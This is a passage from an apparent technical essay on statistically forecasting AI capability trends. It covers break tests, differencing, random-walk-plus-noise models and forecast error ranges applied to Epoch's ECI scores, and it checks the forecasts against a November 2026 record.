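The first term in the formula treats the 17 residuals as independent. With 17 records, BIC is lower with the break if the break reduces the sum of squared residuals by more than 28%, and Epoch's published figures imply a reduction of 42%. But in a random walk of 17 evenly spaced steps with constant drift, adding a bend at the middle score reduces the expected sum of squared residuals from $19\sigma^2$ to $11.7\sigma^2$, or by 38%. This exceeds the 28% threshold even though the drift never changes and the bend's date is fixed in advance rather than chosen for the best fit.

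An F statistic makes the same comparison by dividing the reduction in squared misses by the average squared miss that remains, allowing for the fitted parameters. For Epoch's bend it is about 10. If there were no bend, the errors were independent and the date was fixed in advance, a value that high would occur less than 1% of the time. Allowing for the search over dates raises this to roughly 4%. But for the random walk with no change in drift, the corresponding ratio of averages is about 9, so dependence between the errors weakens the evidence more than the search does.

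Resampling does not rule out a break that arose by chance. Epoch drew 2,000 new sets of points from the 17 records, and the model with a break had the better BIC in about 80% of them. Every set came from the same history, so a chance slow stretch followed by a chance fast one would appear in nearly all of them.

Taking first differences avoids most of the problem, because the changes in a random walk are independent and a change in drift is a change in their average. In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (1993), Donald Andrews worked out how large a test statistic must be when the break date comes from a search. For one coefficient, the 5% critical value is 3.84 if the date is known and about 8.7 if the search covers the middle 70% of the series. With such a search, the difference between the averages before and after the break has to exceed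 about 2.9 standard errors instead of 2.

### Reasoning models as a known cause

The higher threshold is for people who found the date by searching. Someone who expected reasoning models to change the pace, and split the series at their release for that reason, can use the lower one. Epoch's September 2026 table makes it possible to try this. From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 there are 18 record scores and 17 changes. Suppose the variance of each change is proportional to the time it took. The result then depends on how we treat the change from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini, a gain of 6.6 points in 12 weeks:

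| Treatment of the step to o1-mini | Points a year before | Points a year after | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the earlier period | 7.0 | 14.9 | 1.4 |
| Left out | 3.0 | 14.9 | 2.4 |
| Part of the later period | 3.0 | 16.5 | 2.6 |

With so few changes, the 5% threshold for a known break date is about 2.1. The last row, which passes, is the natural choice because o1-mini was itself a reasoning model. Leaving out the step is a stricter test of whether the slope changed as well as the level, and that result passes too. A forecaster who accepts reasoning models as the cause therefore has moderate evidence of a faster pace, even if the series has a unit root.

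Without that outside reason, the evidence is too weak. If we search for the best date and require at least three changes on each side, we get May 2024, straight after GPT-4o, with a difference of 2.7 standard errors, which is below the 2.9 needed.

The earlier pace also depends heavily on GPT-4, the first record in the series, whose score has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score was at the bottom of that range, the pace before reasoning models was 7.3 points a year, not 3.0. METR's results also indicate that progress sped up, but they depend partly on GPT-4 too. METR's new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4, which helped to shorten the doubling time from 2023 onward.

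The case for a real break doesn't rest on these two series alone, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compares several trend curves and finds an acceleration in three of four measures: the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast.

The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Models get only five attempts at each task and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which developers can use for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. One would expect this pattern if reasoning training caused the break. Epoch cautions that it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, too little to detect a break reliably.

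The trend may also break at different dates for different developers. In a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argued that the acceleration of 2024 was OpenAI's and that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025. Epoch's September data are consistent with the later change. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by 22.4 points a year from there to Claude Fable 5. A flaw in the index would probably have affected both companies at once, so the separate dates make measurement error a less likely explanation. They also mean that a change in the frontier's slope may reflect which company is in the lead.

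The cause of Anthropic's speed-up is disputed. Nostalgebraist suggested that reasoning training produced gains later there than at other labs. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 in Anthropic's own version of the index and thought AI had probably driven much of it, though it had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

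The estimated change in slope depends on the shape of the fit. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data well. Over several years, a ratio of 1.63 gives quite different forecasts from a ratio of 1.9.

### A routine for choosing the window

Forecasters should choose the start and end dates before estimating the slope, for reasons that do not depend on how fast the scores rose. For the ECI, the release of the first reasoning models is a reasonable start, and the latest record in a single download of the index is a reasonable end. If the forecast allows for a break, they should take its date from an event and also report the result without the break. If they search the data for the date instead, they should use the higher critical values that a search requires and test for a break in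 the changes in scores rather than in their levels.

An analysis should also report the trend for every other reasonable window. The 13 records contain 15 pairs of start and end dates at least a year apart. Across them, the drift ranges from 11.9 to 16.1 points a year and the least-squares slope from 12.1 to 14.6. These windows overlap and share most of the same shocks, so the spread of their estimates is not a confidence interval. It is much narrower than the range of roughly 9 to 19 points a year that a random walk implies for the slope.

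Then drop the end points one at a time:

| Records dropped | Drift, points a year | Least-squares slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 14.2 |
| o1-mini | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| o1-mini and o1 | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | 14.8 | 13.4 |

Dropping records from the middle is much less useful. It leaves the estimated drift unchanged, which can make the estimate look more robust than it is. *A Simple Diagnostic for Time-Series and Panel-Data Regressions* (Crump, Gospodinov and Gaffney, 2024) explains that when observations depend on each other, removing one does not isolate its influence. In a random walk, a shock that first appears in one record is also present in all later ones.

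Their alternative is to split the data into slow and fast waves and leave out one wave at a time, which shows whether a result depends on a single slow movement. A line fitted against time nearly always does, because a steady trend is itself a slow movement. The end-point check is simpler, and its result for the ECI is fairly reassuring. No single record accounts for the pace of about 14 points a year, although dropping o1-mini or Claude Fable 5 changes the drift by 0.7 to 1.4 points.

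## Deciding whether to take first differences

With the window fixed, a forecaster can fit a line to the scores or average the changes between them. For the ECI, the two methods give similar rates, 14.2 and 14.9 points a year, but very different standard errors.

### What differencing fixes and what it costs

The changes in a random walk with drift are independent, so the standard error of their mean is the ordinary one, the standard deviation of the changes divided by the square root of their number.

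Differencing has a cost if the scores instead scatter independently around a line. The changes are then

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = b + e_t - e_{t-1}$$

and each error enters two neighbouring changes with opposite signs. A score that is two points too high adds two points to the change before it and takes two points off the change after it. If the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the changes have variance $2\sigma^2$ and neighbouring changes have covariance $-\sigma^2$, so their lag-1 autocorrelation is −0.5. Statisticians call this over-differencing.

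Ignoring the scores between the first and last is also costly here, because they hold information about the line. The average change has a variance of $2\sigma^2/(n-1)^2$ for $n$ evenly spaced scores, compared with $12\sigma^2/[n(n^2-1)]$ for the fitted slope. The usual standard error of the average change is also wrong, because it treats the changes as independent when their errors mostly cancel. Working through the algebra, the formula gives an average variance of

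$$\frac{2n\sigma^2}{(n-1)^2}$$

This is exactly $n$ times the true variance, so the standard error is too large by a factor of about $\sqrt n$.

The next table compares the two mistakes. "Extra variance" is the variance of the slope estimate divided by its variance under the right method.

| Scores | Line fitted to a random walk: extra variance | Its standard error is too small by | Differencing independent errors: extra variance | Its standard error is too large by |
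|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.12 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 1.16 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.19 | 12.1 | 17 | 10 |

Fitting a line to a random walk gives a reasonable slope estimate but a standard error that is far too small, while differencing a trend-stationary series makes the estimate less accurate and its standard error too large.

Most series probably fall between these extremes. With 13 evenly spaced scores and first-order autoregressive errors, differencing gives the more accurate slope once about 63% of each error carries over to the next score. With 100 scores, that threshold rises to about 92%, based on the large-sample results of Canjels and Watson. They also show that fitting a line is safer when persistence is unknown. If the first score's error is typical of the rest, the line's efficiency is at least about 75% of the best attainable, whereas the efficiency of differencing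 falls towards zero in a long series with stationary errors.

In *Money, income, and sunspots*, Plosser and Schwert (1978) considered unnecessary differencing a smaller mistake than failing to difference a series with a unit root. Using annual income data from 1897 to 1960, they argued that economists should estimate many relationships in changes rather than levels. Ignoring a unit root can make unrelated series seem related, while unnecessary differencing does little harm if the researcher checks the errors and allows for the negative autocorrelation it creates.

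The argument for differencing is strongest for regressions of one variable on another, where the relationship may not exist. Few people doubt that AI scores have a trend, so the main reason to difference a capability series is to avoid false confidence. A forecaster can also do that by keeping the fitted slope and giving it a wider standard error.

### Differencing records with uneven gaps

A change over 104 days should be larger than one over 16 days, and its shocks have had longer to accumulate. Let $g_i$ be the gap in years before record $i$. A random walk with drift $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$ then gives

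$$y_i - y_{i-1} = \mu g_i + \sigma\sqrt{g_i}\,\varepsilon_i$$

where the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent with mean zero and variance one. To put the shocks on a common scale, use the estimated drift $\hat\mu$ to subtract the expected gain from each change, then divide by the square root of the gap:

$$z_i = \frac{(y_i - y_{i-1}) - \hat\mu g_i}{\sqrt{g_i}}$$

Dividing each score change by the time gap itself would give too much weight to short gaps. The 2.43 points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 took 16 days, a pace of 55 points a year. Averaging the 12 annualised rates gives 19.1 points a year, well above the true average of 14.9.

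These are the changes in Epoch AI's series, with the scaled departures in points per square-root year:

| New record | Gap in days | Gain | Expected gain | Scaled departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96 | 6.03 | 3.91 | +4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | 1.96 | 4.23 | −4.3 |
| o3 | 16 | 2.43 | 0.65 | +8.5 |
| o3-pro | 55 | 0.45 | 2.24 | −4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 2.49 | 2.36 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 61 | 0.29 | 2.48 | −5.4 |
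| Gemini 3 Pro | 42 | 2.77 | 1.71 | +3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 23 | 2.01 | 0.94 | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 56 | 1.15 | 2.28 | −2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 28 | 2.33 | 1.14 | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 49 | 3.16 | 1.99 | +3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 0.77 | 1.91 | −3.2 |

The squares of the scaled departures add up to 232.8. Dividing by 11, because estimating the drift uses up one of the 12 changes, and taking the square root gives a volatility of 4.6 points per square-root year. The standard error of the drift is the volatility divided by the square root of the series' length in years:

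$$\frac{4.6}{\sqrt{1.74}} = 3.5 \text{ points a year}$$

With 11 degrees of freedom, the 95% range is about 7 to 23 points a year. A 20-point gain would take almost three years at the bottom of that range and less than 11 months at the top.

This standard error is higher than the 2.3 from assuming a random walk and estimating its shocks from the scatter around the fitted line. In a pure random walk, the two standard errors should agree on average. Measurement noise inflates the changes more than the scatter, because each error affects two changes, so the gap is a hint that some of the movement is measurement noise.

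The scaled departures also tend to switch sign, with a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.52. In a pure random walk, the autocorrelation of 12 changes would average about −0.08, with a standard deviation of about 0.25, and would be as low as −0.52 only about 4% of the time. Independent errors around a line would give about −0.43 with these uneven gaps. The sign changes therefore look more like over-differencing or measurement noise than a pure random walk.

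But this evidence depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is low relative to the trend, which makes the gain before it small and the one after it large. Because o3 followed only 16 days later, the scaling magnifies the larger gain. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored at the bottom of its 90% interval, it would have fallen just short of o1 and not set a record. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro leaves the drift unchanged, but lowers the volatility to 3.8 and moves the autocorrelation from −0.52 to −0.19.

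### A random walk measured with noise

Cochrane (1991) described a common habit among economists of testing a series once, classifying it as trend-stationary or difference-stationary, and imposing that form on everything afterwards. A capability series may not suit either label if it combines a random walk with measurement error:

$$y_i = x_i + m_i, \qquad x_i = x_{i-1} + \mu g_i + w_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the underlying level and $m_i$ is the measurement error, with variance $h$. The shock $w_i$ has variance $qg_i$, so $q$ is the variance that a year of shocks adds. With equal gaps $g$, the lag-1 autocorrelation of the changes is

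$$-\frac{h}{qg+2h}$$

The lag-one autocorrelation of a random walk's first differences is zero without measurement error and approaches −0.5 as the error grows relative to the walk's steps. The ECI's value of −0.52 is slightly outside this range, which can easily happen in a sample of 12.

Campbell and Perron (1991) point out in *Pitfalls and Opportunities* that in such a model the lasting effect of a surprise is never larger than its immediate effect.

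A Kalman filter can estimate it. The filter keeps a running estimate of the underlying level and of that estimate's variance, $P$. Before each new record, it adds the drift for the time elapsed to the level, and $qg_i$ to $P$. When the score arrives, the filter moves its estimate towards that score by the fraction

$$K = \frac{P}{P+h}$$

and multiplies $P$ by $1-K$. A noisy test makes $K$ small, so a surprising score changes the estimated level only a little. Long gaps make $K$ larger, because ability has had more time to move. To fit the model, the forecaster runs the filter with different values of $q$ and $h$ and keeps the pair that makes the observed scores most likely.

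The table below shows fits to the 13 ECI records, using a likelihood that accounts for the drift being estimated. The last column gives each likelihood divided by that of the best fit.

| Model | Measurement noise, points | Volatility, points per √year | Drift, points a year | Standard error | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors around a line | 1.2 | 0 | 14.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
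| Random walk plus noise (best fit) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 14.6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Random walk plus noise (larger walk) | 0.8 | 2.3 | 14.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Pure random walk | 0 | 4.6 | 14.9 | 3.5 | 0.2 |

The best-fitting model is a mixture of noise and lasting shocks, with the noise at the low end of what Epoch's published intervals imply. Its 95% range for the drift is about 11 to 18 points a year, which is somewhat too narrow because it treats the split between noise and lasting shocks as known. A pure random walk is the least likely of the four models, but 13 records are too few to rule it out, and they barely distinguish the mixture from independent errors.

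At the average gap of 53 days, the best-fitting filter settles at a $K$ of about 0.52, so it treats roughly half of each surprise as permanent. In this fit, measurement noise makes up 78% of the variance of a change over 53 days, but only 33% over a year. Comparing scores a year apart is therefore a simple way to reduce the share of noise, though this series is long enough for only one such comparison without overlap.

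Farmer and Lafond used a related model for technology costs:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

where the $v_t$ are independent shocks. A $\theta$ of 0 gives a pure random walk, and −1 gives independent errors around a line. Values between them correspond to a random walk measured with noise, and the best ECI fit is equivalent to a $\theta$ of about −0.48. Their individual estimates show how hard $\theta$ is to pin down in short series. Among the 53 technologies they kept for analysis, five had estimates of exactly −1 and three had estimates of exactly +1, the two ends of the permitted range.

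### A drift that changes

Differencing once removes a random walk in the level, but not a random walk in the drift. Suppose that

$$\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

where the $\eta_t$ are independent shocks. The changes in score then have a unit root of their own. An average over the whole sample no longer estimates a fixed quantity, and the recent pace may be a better guide to the next few months than the full average. Campbell and Perron describe another version, due to James Hamilton, in which the drift switches between a low value and a high one.

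The usual symptom of a change in drift is positive autocorrelation in the first differences, so that fast growth tends to follow fast growth. The same pattern can appear when drift is constant. Farmer and Lafond note that if each observation is an average over a year, even a pure random walk will have positively autocorrelated differences. Interpolating between records has a similar effect.

ECI changes have negative autocorrelation, but the drift could still be wandering beneath the noise. The first six changes average 12.8 points a year and the last six average 18.2. If the series is a random walk with a volatility of 4.6, the gap between those averages has a standard error of about 7 points a year, so a gap of 5.4 is unremarkable. If the drift typically moved by 4 points a year over a year, that would add variation with a standard deviation of only about 3 to the gap. So we could easily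 miss a change in pace that would matter a great deal to a long forecast.

Taking second differences is rarely a good way to handle a drift that may be changing. It would remove a wandering drift, but if the series is a random walk with constant drift, the second differences will have an autocorrelation of −0.5. If the series is a straight line with independent errors, the autocorrelation will be −0.67. It is better to have the Kalman filter estimate the drift as it changes, and to check whether a known event explains the change in drift.

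### Tests that allow for either kind of error

Some trend tests do not require settling whether the series has a unit root. *Trend Function Hypothesis Testing in the Presence of Serial Correlation* (Vogelsang, 1998) proposes tests that are valid in large samples whether the errors are stationary or have a unit root, and that do not require estimating the autocorrelation. A correction based on a unit-root statistic allows the same critical value to be used in both cases.

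*A simple, robust and powerful test of the trend hypothesis* (Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor, 2006) combines a statistic suited to levels with one suited to changes, using unit-root and stationarity tests to set the weights. In large samples, the combined statistic follows a standard normal distribution and is as powerful as possible, whether or not the series has a unit root. The paper also provides a slope estimate and a confidence interval, which a forecaster needs more than a test of whether capability has risen.

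*Estimating deterministic trends with an integrated or stationary noise component* (Perron and Yabu, 2009) presents a method that first uses the residuals to estimate the carry-over. If the estimate is close enough to 1, the method sets it to exactly 1. It then fits the trend with a correction for that carry-over, which amounts to differencing when the value is 1. *Testing for Flexible Nonlinear Trends with an Integrated or Stationary Noise Component* (Perron, Shintani and Yabu, 2017) presents a test for smoothly curved trends, which would suit a forecaster who suspects that the pace changes gradually.

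These methods are much less reassuring with 13 records. In the common version of Perron and Yabu's rule, "close enough" means within $1/\sqrt n$ of 1, which here requires a carry-over above 0.72. The ECI estimate is 0.03, so the rule would keep a result close to the ordinary fitted line, with a 95% range of about 13 to 15.5 points a year.

Canjels and Watson also tried a rule that switches between the fitted line and first differences. It uses the line only if $n(\hat\rho-1)$ is below −15, where $\hat\rho$ is the estimated carry-over. With 13 records, $\hat\rho$ would have to be below −0.15, so the same estimate of 0.03 leads to differencing. Both rules make sense in long series, but here they lead to opposite choices because they define "close to a unit root" differently.

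Canjels and Watson's method gives a more conservative confidence interval for the slope. It calculates the interval as if the true carry-over were the highest value consistent with the data. In their simulations, the intervals covered the true slope about as often as intended when the series had a unit root, and more often than intended when it didn't. When they applied the method to growth rates in 128 countries, most of the intervals were wide. For the ECI, a carry-over of 1 is consistent with the data, so the interval would be roughly the same as the one from first differences, 7 to 23, or slightly wider.

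Pötscher and Preinerstorfer (2017), in *Further Results on Size and Power of Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Tests*, proved that many trend tests, including Vogelsang's, can have very high false-positive rates in finite samples if the errors may follow any stationary autoregression on the previous two values. Some of these processes change direction so slowly that they trace an almost straight line over the whole sample, and no finite critical value keeps the false-positive rate down for all of them. This worst-case result does not mean the tests usually fail, but their large-sample guarantees are a weak basis for a narrow range estimated from 13 scores.

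### Regressing scores on compute

Forecasters may want to predict scores from the computing power used in training instead of from the date. If both series have unit roots, a regression in levels can show a relationship where none exists, but differencing can hide a real one.

Two series are cointegrated if each has a unit root but some combination of them is stationary. For example, the ECI and the logarithm of training compute might both wander, while the ECI minus a fixed multiple of log compute always returns to the same level. A regression in levels can then estimate the long-run relationship. Campbell and Perron note that such estimates may converge faster than usual and be robust to many errors in the model, but warn that they can perform poorly in small samples.

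*A Brief Parable of Over-Differencing* (Cochrane, 2018) gives an example of over-differencing from economics. Higher interest rates make people hold less cash, so money changes hands faster. In US data from 1959 to 2011, a regression of the velocity of money on interest rates had a slope of 0.136 and an R² of 0.77. When the regression used quarterly changes in both variables, the slope fell to 0.018 and R² to 0.09. Cochrane argues that differencing had removed the slow movements that the theory explains and left mostly measurement error and short-run adjustment. The relationship was clear in a scatter plot of levels, and four-year changes preserved much of it.

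The same could happen with compute. A developer may release a model months after training it, and the delay may vary between models. Such delays hardly affect a relationship between levels over several years, but when the forecaster compares short-run changes, they can separate a jump in compute from the matching jump in score.

It is therefore worth checking for cointegration first. The check is to regress the score on log compute in levels, adding a time trend if both series might just be rising over time, and then test the residuals for a unit root. The ordinary Dickey–Fuller critical values would reject a unit root too often here, because least squares chooses the coefficients that make the residuals as small as possible. If the test rejects a unit root, the levels regression is reasonable, with standard errors that allow for the remaining autocorrelation. If it does not reject, regressing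 changes in the score on changes in log compute is safer, but in a short series the test may fail to reject only because it has low power. In that case a forecaster should report both regressions and not treat a weak result in changes as proof that compute doesn't matter.

### Choosing a method

The random walk plus noise is the best working model for the ECI. The fitted line and the pure random walk help check how much the range depends on that choice.

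| Sign seen | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Changes have little autocorrelation, and scores stay on one side of the fitted line for long stretches | Random walk with drift | Take first differences, scaled for the gaps |
| Changes have autocorrelation near −0.5, and residuals from the line look independent | Over-differencing, or noise that hides a small random walk | Keep the fitted line, and compare its range with that of a random walk plus noise |
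| Changes have autocorrelation clearly between −0.5 and 0 | Random walk measured with noise | Estimate both parts with a Kalman filter |
| A large gain follows a small one after a very short gap | Error in the score between them | Remove that score and recalculate |
| Changes have positive autocorrelation, or their average shifts | Wandering drift, a break, or averaged or interpolated data | Check how the series was built, then look for a known event or let the drift vary |
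| Scores and compute both wander, but residuals from a levels regression are stationary | Cointegration | Keep the levels regression |
| Scores and compute both wander, and so do the residuals | No stable long-run relationship, or too little data to detect one | Regress changes on changes, and show the levels result beside it |
| Different methods give similar rates but very different ranges | Too few records to measure persistence | Report the ranges from each model |

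## Making a forecast and its error range

A fitted line and a random walk give similar forecasts of the ECI a few months ahead, but very different error ranges. The line's forecast depends little on whether the latest record was above or below trend, while the random walk's forecast starts from that record.

### The two error formulas

For a line fitted to $n$ scores with dates $t_i$, the forecast for a later date $t^*$ is $\hat a + \hat b t^*$. If the errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the forecast error has variance

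$$\sigma^2\left[1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t^*-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}\right]$$

The 1 accounts for the scatter of the new score around the true trend, and $1/n$ accounts for uncertainty about the height of the line at the average date, $\bar t$. The last term accounts for uncertainty about the slope, and only this term grows as the forecast moves further ahead.

For a random walk, the forecast $\tau$ steps ahead is $y_t + \hat\mu\tau$. Farmer and Lafond separate its error into two parts:

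$$\tau(\mu-\hat\mu) + (n_{t+1} + \dots + n_{t+\tau})$$

The sum in brackets contains the $\tau$ shocks still to come. If each has variance $K^2$, together they contribute $\tau K^2$. The other part comes from the drift estimate, which is an average of $m$ past changes and has variance $K^2/m$. An error in the drift repeats at every step, so it contributes $\tau^2K^2/m$. Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the variances add:

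$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

If the drift is estimated from 12 past changes, the forecast error one step ahead has variance $1.08K^2$, where $K$ is the standard deviation of each shock. Nearly all of this comes from the next shock. At 12 steps the variance is $24K^2$, half from future shocks and half from error in the estimated drift. Beyond 12 steps, the drift error contributes more than the shocks.

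The forecaster also has to estimate $K$, so the range should use a Student t distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom instead of a normal one. The expected squared error, measured against the estimated $K^2$, rises by a factor of $(m-1)/(m-3)$, which is 1.2 for 12 changes and 2 for 5.

Farmer and Lafond credit the formula, without that last factor, to a 1991 paper by Sampson. Sampson also showed that uncertainty about the slope adds a $\tau^2$ term in both models. Both ranges therefore widen in proportion to the length of the forecast when it extends far enough ahead, differing only in size. With 13 evenly spaced scores, the coefficient on $\tau^2$ is $K^2/12$ for the random walk and $\sigma^2/182$ for the line.

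AI records arrive at irregular intervals, so it is better to count years than steps. If $\sigma$ is now the volatility per square-root year, $T$ the time from the first record to the last, and $h$ the time ahead, the random-walk variance becomes

$$\sigma^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{T}\right)$$

The number of records matters only for estimating $\sigma$. For the 13 ECI records, $T$ is 1.74 years, so errors in the drift make up the larger part of the forecast error for dates after early March 2028.

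The next table gives the 95% range around each forecast, in ECI points on either side. The ranges are based on the volatility of 4.6 and the best-fitting mixture from the previous section, and they don't include uncertainty about the mixture's split between noise and lasting shocks.

| Time after June 2026 | Fitted line | Random walk plus noise | Pure random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 | 4.2 | 8.1 |
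| 1 year | 3.6 | 5.9 | 12.7 |
| 2 years | 4.6 | 9.3 | 21.0 |
| 5 years | 8.4 | 19.2 | 44.6 |

At five years, the line's range amounts to about seven months of progress either side, and the pure random walk's to three years.

The formulas apply to the logarithm of a time horizon, so the forecast and its error range have to be converted back to hours. A range of two doublings either side of eight hours runs from two hours to 32. The converted central forecast is the median. The mean is higher, because an error of one doubling adds eight hours on the high side but removes only four on the low side. Farmer and Lafond forecast median costs, partly because the mean also depends on the variance and grows without limit over long periods.

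### The test on technology costs

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula by forecasting from past dates. They collected cost series for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. At each possible date they estimated drift and volatility from the last five yearly changes, then forecast every later year in the series, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

The technologies ranged from transistors, whose cost fell by about 39% a year, to milk, whose cost fell by about 2%. To pool the forecast errors, Farmer and Lafond divided each one by the volatility estimated when the forecast was made. They judged the results against simulated copies of the whole dataset because forecasts from neighbouring years overlap and share errors.

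The squared errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as $\tau + \tau^2/m$ implies, but were about twice as large as the simple random walk predicted. Changes in cost seemed to be positively autocorrelated, which corresponds to a positive $\theta$ in the moving-average model from the previous section. Over long periods, $\theta$ multiplies the error variance by about

$$\frac{(1+\theta)^2}{1+\theta^2}$$

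A $\theta$ of 0.63, which makes this factor 1.9, matched the observed errors across all 20 years, though only barely for forecasts one year ahead. The tests clearly rejected a $\theta$ of zero.

The value $\theta = 0.63$ is less certain than the overall pattern. Farmer and Lafond chose it to fit the forecast errors, so the match in average size is expected. The fit of this one value across 20 forecast lengths is better evidence. A weighted average of the estimates for individual technologies gave only 0.25, which the tests also rejected. Yearly averaging probably explains some of the autocorrelation, but averaging a pure random walk produces a correlation of only about 0.25 between successive changes, while a $\theta$ of 0.63 implies 0.45. Occasional changes in trend, which Farmer and Lafond left in the data and did not model, may explain part of the rest.

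As the number of past changes used in a forecast rose from 4 to 16, the errors shrank about as much as a constant drift would imply. Beyond 11 years, the forecasts showed some evidence of bias, with costs falling slightly more slowly than predicted.

Most of the series were too short for unit-root tests, so the main empirical argument for treating technology trends as random walks is that the forecasts were consistent with a unit root. According to Farmer and Lafond, an earlier study of similar data by Nagy and colleagues used trend-stationary models and made less accurate short-term forecasts.

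Their forecast for solar panel prices uses the formula to add an error range to the trend line. Prices had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 yearly changes, with a volatility of 0.15 in log units. Continuing that pace from 2013 to 2030 implies a fall of 1.7 log units, or more than 80%. The full formula gives a standard error of about 1.03, so an unchanged price would be 1.65 standard errors above the forecast. This implies about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

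### Forecasting from production or compute

A forecaster might hope to narrow the range by using a cause of progress instead of the date. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested this on 51 products and technologies. An experience curve says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. They estimated it in first differences:

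$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \omega(x_t-x_{t-1}) + \eta_t$$

where $y$ is log cost, $x$ is log cumulative production, $\omega$ is the effect of production on cost and $\eta_t$ is a shock with variance $\sigma_\eta^2$. Writing $X_i$ for the change in $x$ in year $i$, the forecast error has variance

$$\sigma_\eta^2\left(\tau + \frac{(\sum_{\text{future}} X_i)^2}{\sum_{\text{past}} X_i^2}\right)$$

If production always grows at the same rate $r$, the fraction becomes $(\tau r)^2/(mr^2)$, or $\tau^2/m$. This is the random-walk formula, with a drift of $\omega r$. Cumulative production grew smoothly for most of the products, and Lafond and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly. Uneven growth in production would have made $\omega$ easier to estimate.

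The comparison also slightly favoured the experience curve because Lafond and colleagues assumed that future production was known. In practice, a forecaster would have to predict production too.

While training compute grows at a steady rate, forecasting AI scores from compute is unlikely to be more accurate than forecasting them from the date, because the two regressions contain much the same information. A regression on compute is useful for predicting what would happen if compute growth slowed, but only if compute is a cause of the scores. A good forecasting record under steady growth doesn't establish that it is.

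### What carries over to AI scores

The error formula follows from the random-walk model, so it holds for any series with constant drift and independent shocks. Whether AI scores fit that description is an empirical question, and the evidence from technology costs helps only partly.

The autocorrelation correction used for technology costs probably should not be applied to ECI scores. Changes in technology costs were positively autocorrelated, which widens the error range, but changes between ECI records are negatively autocorrelated. The best-fitting mixture of random walk and noise corresponds to a $\theta$ of −0.48. Over long periods, this multiplies the variance by 0.22 and makes the range about half as wide as a pure random walk's, whereas the technology-cost correction would multiply the variance by 1.9 and make the range 38% wider.

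Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies were more volatile. Their fit puts volatility at 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both in log units. If five ECI points equal one doubling of the time horizon, the drift of 14.9 points a year is about 2.1 log units, which implies a volatility of around 11 points. The volatility estimated from the ECI's own changes is 4.6 points. Either AI progress has been unusually steady for its speed, or 21 months was too short to include a large shock. The comparison is rough because the fastest technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, improved by only 0.84 log units a year.

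Unlike a cost, which can rise or fall, a record score cannot fall, so part of the random walk's range for a short forecast may be impossible because it is below the current record. Epoch can also revise its scores, whereas costs are measured in dollars and adjusted at most for inflation.

### Forecasting the record of 9 November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and set an ECI record of 174. The last of the 13 records in Epoch AI's September data is Claude Fable 5's score of 162.48, from 153 days (0.419 years) earlier.

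The random walk adds the drift for that period:

$$162.48 + 14.86 \times 0.419 = 168.7$$

Its standard error is

$$4.6\sqrt{0.419 + \frac{0.419^2}{1.739}} = 3.3$$

For the fitted line, 9 November is 1.176 years after the average date, and the squared deviations of the dates add up to 3.389. The standard error is therefore

$$1.16\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{13} + \frac{1.176^2}{3.389}} = 1.4$$

A 95% range with 11 degrees of freedom extends 2.20 standard errors either side.

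| Method | Forecast | 95% range | Standard errors from forecast to 174 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted line | 167.9 | 164.8–171.0 | 4.3 |
| Random walk plus noise | 168.7 | 164.8–172.7 | 2.9 |
| Pure random walk | 168.7 | 161.4–176.0 | 1.6 |

The central forecasts are less than a point apart, and all are more than five points too low. Only the pure random walk's range includes the outcome. The mixture's range misses it, even though the mixture fitted the 13 records best. About 4% of the pure random walk's distribution is below 162.48, which is too low for a new record.

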